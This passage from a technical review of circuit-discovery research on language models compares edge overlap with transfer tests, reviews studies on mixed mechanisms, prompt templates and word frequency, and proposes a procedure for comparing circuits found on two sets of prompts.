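- An exact description of the test, including the replacement values, the metric, the token positions, the order of averaging, and whether the test is edge-level or source-level. A claim about particular edges needs an edge-level test.
- Scores on prompts that played no part in finding the circuit, with the spread across prompts as well as the average.
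- Results with at least two kinds of replacement value. If only zeros work, or only zeros fail, the paper should explain why.
- A comparison with random circuits of the same size and with smaller versions of the proposed circuit.
- A completeness test that searches for the worst cases instead of relying on random removals.
- Separate evidence for what each component does, since a faithful set of edges can come with a wrong explanation.
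- When a paper prefers one circuit to another of similar faithfulness, the number of answers on which each agrees with the full model.

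## Whether one circuit covers the whole task

Researchers find each circuit using a particular set of prompts. Repeating the search with a different template, rarer words or an extra person in the sentence will usually return different edges. The model may process the new prompts by a different mechanism, or it may use the same mechanism while the search keeps a different one of several sets of edges that work equally well. Comparing diagrams of the two circuits can't show which explanation is right, so researchers also run each circuit on the other's prompts.

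### Edge overlap and transfer

Researchers usually compare two circuits by edge overlap, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. A difference in size can make the overlap low even when one circuit contains the other. If all 100 edges of one circuit appear in another that has 400, the overlap is only 25 percent. Overlap also counts every edge equally. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 90 have an overlap of 82 percent, but one of the edges they don't share may be the only one in its circuit that brings in information from the prompt.

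A transfer test measures performance instead. The researcher runs the circuit from set A on prompts from set B, replacing everything outside the circuit as in an ordinary faithfulness test, and compares the score with that of B's own circuit. The researcher then repeats the test with A and B swapped.

The two measures can give different answers, as Hanna and colleagues found when they compared circuits for ten tasks in five models. Five of the tasks were formal, meaning they tested grammar, word forms or word meanings. The other five were functional and required facts, reasoning or keeping track of a situation, as IOI does. Some neuroscientists argue that one network in the human brain handles the formal side of language and is separate from the regions used for reasoning. If language models were organised the same way, formal circuits should resemble one another and differ from functional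 ones.

| Pair of tasks | Median edge overlap | Median faithfulness on the other task |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal | 15% | 0.11 |
| Two functional | 11% | 0.14 |
| One of each | 11% | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

The median overlap across all pairs was 11 percent, far above the about 0.5 percent expected by chance for two random sets that each contain 1 percent of a model's edges. But formal circuits overlapped with one another hardly more than with functional ones. Grouping the tasks by overlap mixed the two kinds, while grouping them by transfer put all five formal tasks together. The separation was clearer when Hanna and colleagues built circuits from whole components or single neurons instead of edges.

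They argue that transfer is a valid measure of similarity because it gives more weight to the edges that matter most. Much of the overlap came from connections between MLP layers, all of which appeared in every circuit. Still, each circuit scored at least 0.85 on its own task, so a score of 0.11 means a formal circuit mostly fails on other formal tasks. The results suggest that formal tasks have something in common, but not that one mechanism handles them all.

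### A faithful circuit can combine two mechanisms

Rai and colleagues tested what happens when the prompts for a single circuit search require different mechanisms. They searched Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using a mix of addition problems and entity binding problems, in which the model names the object in a given box. Each circuit contained 5 percent of the model's edges.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
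|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each of the first two circuits fails on the other's task, so the model probably does the two tasks differently. The circuit from the mixture does at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit, so its scores alone would give a researcher no reason to suspect that it combined two mechanisms.

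Almost all of its edges also appeared in the single-task circuits. Of its edges, 28 percent appeared in both, 15 percent only in the addition circuit, 55 percent only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2 percent in neither. The circuit's size probably helps to hide the mixture. The model has on the order of a million edges, so a 5 percent circuit contains tens of thousands, which is more than enough for two mechanisms.

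### Variants of one task

A dataset for a single task could be a mixture too. To test this, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks. Some changed the complexity, for example by adding a third person to an IOI sentence. Others changed the syntax or the kind of item, such as using letters in place of names. The researchers found a circuit for each variant and ran transfer tests on 136 pairs across three models.

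| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The seven pairs that fail in both directions are the best evidence for different mechanisms within a task, but one-way transfer has more than one possible explanation. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but the circuit for two numbers didn't work for three, possibly because the longer task includes the shorter one.

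*Circuit Compositions* (Mondorf, Wold and Plank, 2025) reports similar cases in a small model trained to edit strings of symbols. The circuit for writing a string twice could also copy it once, with 90 percent accuracy. The copying circuit never wrote a string twice, although copying twice would in principle be enough. Mondorf and colleagues tested circuits on new tasks using replacement values averaged over each circuit's original task, which may have contributed to failures like this one.

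Position mattered a lot in entity binding. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit found on questions about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Edge overlap was 60 to 76 percent between circuits for neighbouring positions, but 41 percent between those for the first and eighth.

Across all pairs, however, overlap predicted transfer poorly. Median overlap was 54 percent for pairs that transferred both ways, 55 percent for pairs that transferred one way and 45 percent for pairs that transferred neither way.

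The totals mostly describe entity binding, which supplies 101 of the 136 pairs. Rai and colleagues counted a transfer as failed if the circuit fell short of the variant's own circuit by more than a noise estimate. They estimated the noise by resampling the test prompts, which leaves out the variation that comes from repeating the search. Some of the smaller failures in the totals might therefore have occurred even between two circuits for the same variant.

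### Grouping prompts before the search

Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts into groups first and then finding a circuit for each group. Their method, DCD-Cluster, works as follows:

1. Use EAP-IG to score every edge separately for each prompt.
2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99 percent of the total score.
3. Compress these sets to 20 numbers per prompt and cluster prompts with similar numbers.
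4. Run an ordinary circuit search on each cluster.

In GPT-2 small, the method divided a mixture of IOI and sequence completion prompts into seven clusters, none of which contained prompts from both tasks. Each circuit worked on one task and had almost no effect on the other.

Within a task, clustering kept the variants apart in all seven pairs that showed no transfer in either direction. But the circuits found from those clusters clearly separated the two variants in only four of the seven pairs, and less clearly in a fifth. Circuits from random groups showed a separation in two. For pairs with one-way or two-way transfer, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. The researchers also had to specify how many variants to look for within a task, because the method's automatic choice produced too many groups.

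They therefore treat each cluster as a hypothesis. Clusters show that different edges scored highly, which can happen even when the mechanism is the same, so the resulting circuits still need transfer tests.

### Templates and families of prompts

Several studies report that rewording a task changes its circuit. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) separates this effect from the variation caused by drawing a new sample of prompts with the same wording.

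CEAP changes how EAP-IG scores edges, to reduce the sampling variation. EAP-IG multiplies an activation's total change by the average gradient, while CEAP multiplies each step's change by the gradient at that step and adds up the results. Suppose an activation rises by 3 in the first of two steps, where the gradient is 1, and by 1 in the second, where the gradient is 0, so the metric rises by 3. EAP-IG gives 4 × 0.5 = 2, and CEAP gives (3 × 1) + (1 × 0) = 3. In repeated searches on new samples, CEAP's circuits overlapped with each other at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more.

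Rewording had a much larger effect. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The prompts fell into two groups of templates. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. Circuits for IOI and the greater-than task also differed between templates.

Training a model with few non-zero weights didn't solve the problem. Sparser models had more overlap between templates, but the overlap between unrelated tasks rose by a similar amount. Wu and colleagues conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, since nobody can list every possible template. Their evidence is mostly edge overlap, and they did not systematically test whether circuits transfer between templates. They do report one case in which patching a circuit taken from another prompt to encourage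 plural verbs made the model favour singular ones.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, studied both the edges and the information that components exchange. Their method needs one run and no corrupted input. When an attention head attends from one token to another, the method splits the residual stream at those tokens into contributions from earlier components, along the directions that the head's queries and keys read. It then removes the largest contributions until the head's attention falls below a threshold. The removed contributions become edges, and the method repeats the process on the heads they came from.

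IOI circuits for individual prompts formed clear families. In GPT-2 small, the families depended on the order of the names, and in Pythia-160M on smaller changes of wording. The same heads often appeared in different families but received different signals. Franco and colleagues interpret the families as different mechanisms for finding the recipient. The different signals are stronger evidence for this than different edges would be, but part of the effect of name order could have a simpler explanation. The S-inhibition heads carry the position of the repeated name, which changes when the names swap places, even if the algorithm stays the same.

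The number of families may also depend on the similarity threshold the researcher chooses. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, divided addition problems into 64 types by the number of digits in each number, and compared how Gemma-2-2B's edges ranked in importance for each type. When the required correlation between rankings was 0.6, the types formed about five families. At 0.4 they formed one, and as the threshold approached 1, every type became its own family.

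The families correspond to differences in the model's behaviour. Problems with the longer number first belonged to a different family from those with the longer number second, and swapping the two numbers changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points in some cases. But a claim that a model has "five addition circuits" is incomplete unless it states the threshold.

### Many circuits that do the same thing

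In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues kept the task and the template fixed and changed only how common the words were. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five again, and the model had to produce the target. All the words in a prompt came from one of four frequency bands or, in a control condition, from all four in proportion to their frequency. The researchers ran ACDC three times for each of the five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

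In the largest model, nearly all the difference between circuits from different bands came from repeating the search. Two circuits from different bands had an average overlap of only 37 percent, which made them look specialised, but two circuits from the same band had an overlap of 39 percent. Only about a quarter of the edges for a given band appeared in all three runs, yet circuits from different runs performed equally well on one another's prompts.

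The researchers then tested the edges that ACDC had found for only one band. They started with the edges common to all five conditions, added one band's own edges, and measured how much accuracy rose on that band and on the others.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on the edges' own band | Gain on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 80% | 76% | 12.2 points | 9.9 points |
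| Pythia-160M | 59% | 56% | 30.4 points | 28.2 points |
| Pythia-410M | 45% | 43% | 45.0 points | 43.4 points |
| Pythia-1B | 48% | 47% | 51.3 points | 48.5 points |
| Pythia-1.4B | 39% | 37% | 75.6 points | 73.3 points |

Edges that seemed specific to rare words helped almost as much with common ones. The edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 percent of the full circuits' performance in every model above 70M parameters. Requiring an edge to appear in all five conditions was too strict. The remaining edges kept 71 percent of the accuracy in the smallest model and only 14 percent in the largest, probably because ACDC had chosen different routes in different runs.

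Some one-way transfer depended on circuit size. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words got 92 percent of prompts with common words right, while circuits found on common words got 72 percent of prompts with rarer words right. The rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the other circuits' edges. In a second experiment, on subject-verb agreement, the rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. The circuits still transferred well between common and rarer words.

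Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that the models reached their answer in later layers when the words were rarer. Word frequency affected the timing, but the mechanism appears to be the same.

### Scoring extra connections

Source-level tests can hide this because they also keep the outgoing edges that the search rejected. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the edges common to all five conditions this way, accuracy was between 51 and 99 percent, compared with 12 to 62 percent when only the selected edges were active. The gap grew from 22 percentage points in the smallest model to 85 in the largest.

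A source-level transfer test is therefore too easy to pass, and passing it doesn't show that the circuit's own edges are enough for the other prompts.

### Whether the tests could have missed a difference

Finding no difference between bands is informative only if the tests could have detected one. As a positive control, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt indicated whether to copy a word from the prompt or to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those seven, removing attention heads mainly harmed copying, while removing MLP layers mainly harmed the memorised answers.

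The same procedure that had found no functional difference between frequency bands found a clear one in this control. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79 percent and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 21 percent, not far above the 14 percent expected from their sizes, and adding the edges specific to one rule did not help on the other. The control shows that the method can detect two mechanisms that use different kinds of component, but not that it would detect a subtler division in a model trained on ordinary text.

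The transfer test had an 80 percent chance of detecting an own-band advantage as small as 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The five advantages in the table above range from 1.6 to 2.9 points before rounding, and all are statistically significant.

Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute them to the replacement values, which came from other prompts in the same band, because the advantage disappeared when they used zeros instead. But with zeros, the three larger models could barely do the task, so there was almost nothing to compare. With average activations, the advantage was not significant, though in the largest model the edges raised accuracy by 14.1 points on their own band and 9.3 on others. A small contribution specific to word frequency remains possible. The tests also treated an edge as the same at every token position, so they could miss differences in the positions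 where the model uses it.

### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Different circuits can be equally valid even on identical prompts. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, showed this in networks small enough to check every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR. They found four kinds of ambiguity:

- Many different circuits reproduced the network's answers perfectly.
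- A single circuit allowed several consistent accounts of what its neurons computed.
- Two different algorithms both passed interchange interventions with perfect scores.
- Each algorithm passed when matched to several different sets of neurons.

XOR can be computed as "either input, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Both give the same answers through different intermediate steps. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one value. Méloux and colleagues conclude that the standard tests don't make explanations identifiable in this sense. They suggest that researchers could settle for explanations that predict the network's behaviour or help control it, or adopt stricter criteria.

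The problem also appears in language models, though toy networks might exaggerate it. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) report in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* two subgraphs for IOI that both answer every prompt correctly but overlap by only 4.1 percent. Low overlap between circuits for two kinds of prompt is therefore weak evidence of two mechanisms, because two circuits for the same kind of prompt can also overlap very little.

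### Where the results conflict

The main findings of Rai and colleagues and of Bayat Makou and colleagues are compatible, because adding a person or asking about a different position in a list can change the computation a model has to do, while replacing common words with rarer ones in a copying task doesn't. The two studies also agree where they overlap. Sequence completion is nearly the same task as the copying task in the Pythia study, and all nine sequence-completion pairs transferred both ways.

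Low overlap between two circuits does not by itself establish that they use different mechanisms. In the Pythia models, circuits with overlaps as low as 37 percent were interchangeable, while the pairs that failed transfer tests in both directions in Rai and colleagues' study had a median overlap of 45 percent. Wu and colleagues treat low overlap between templates as a sign that the model uses redundant algorithms. Their results may well reflect different mechanisms, but transfer tests are needed to confirm this.

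One-way transfer is also ambiguous. Circuit size explains it in the copying experiment, but can't explain the 86 one-way pairs that Rai and colleagues found, because they gave all their circuits for a model the same share of its edges. Some variants may still need fewer edges than others, which would leave room in their circuits for edges that happen to help on other variants.

### A procedure for comparing two sets of prompts

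1. Build two sets of prompts that differ in one respect, and keep separate test prompts for each. If a set may contain several mechanisms, cluster it first and treat the clusters as provisional.
2. Run the search at least three times on each set, with a new sample of prompts each time. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least five runs for models with a billion parameters or more.
3. Keep the edges that recur in most runs, then test the resulting circuit again. If the runs chose between several equivalent routes, a majority vote may have removed all of them.
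4. Compare the overlap between the two sets with the overlap between repeated runs on the same set. Only a difference beyond the variation between runs needs explaining.
5. Run edge-level transfer tests in both directions, using the same replacement values and measure throughout. Compare each result with the score of the other set's own circuit, and report the smallest difference the test could have detected.
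6. If transfer works in only one direction, enlarge the circuit that failed and test it again. If a modest increase is enough, the original circuit may just have been too small.
7. If transfer fails in both directions, look for independent evidence of two mechanisms, such as components whose removal harms one set of prompts but not the other.

Successful transfer in both directions shows that the two circuits are interchangeable on these prompts, but a model could still contain two separate routes that each work on both sets. A researcher can test for this by removing the edges unique to each circuit from the full model, first separately and then together. If the behaviour survives each removal alone but not both together, the model has two routes. Bayat Makou and colleagues didn't run this test, so their results don't show how many routes the Pythia models have.
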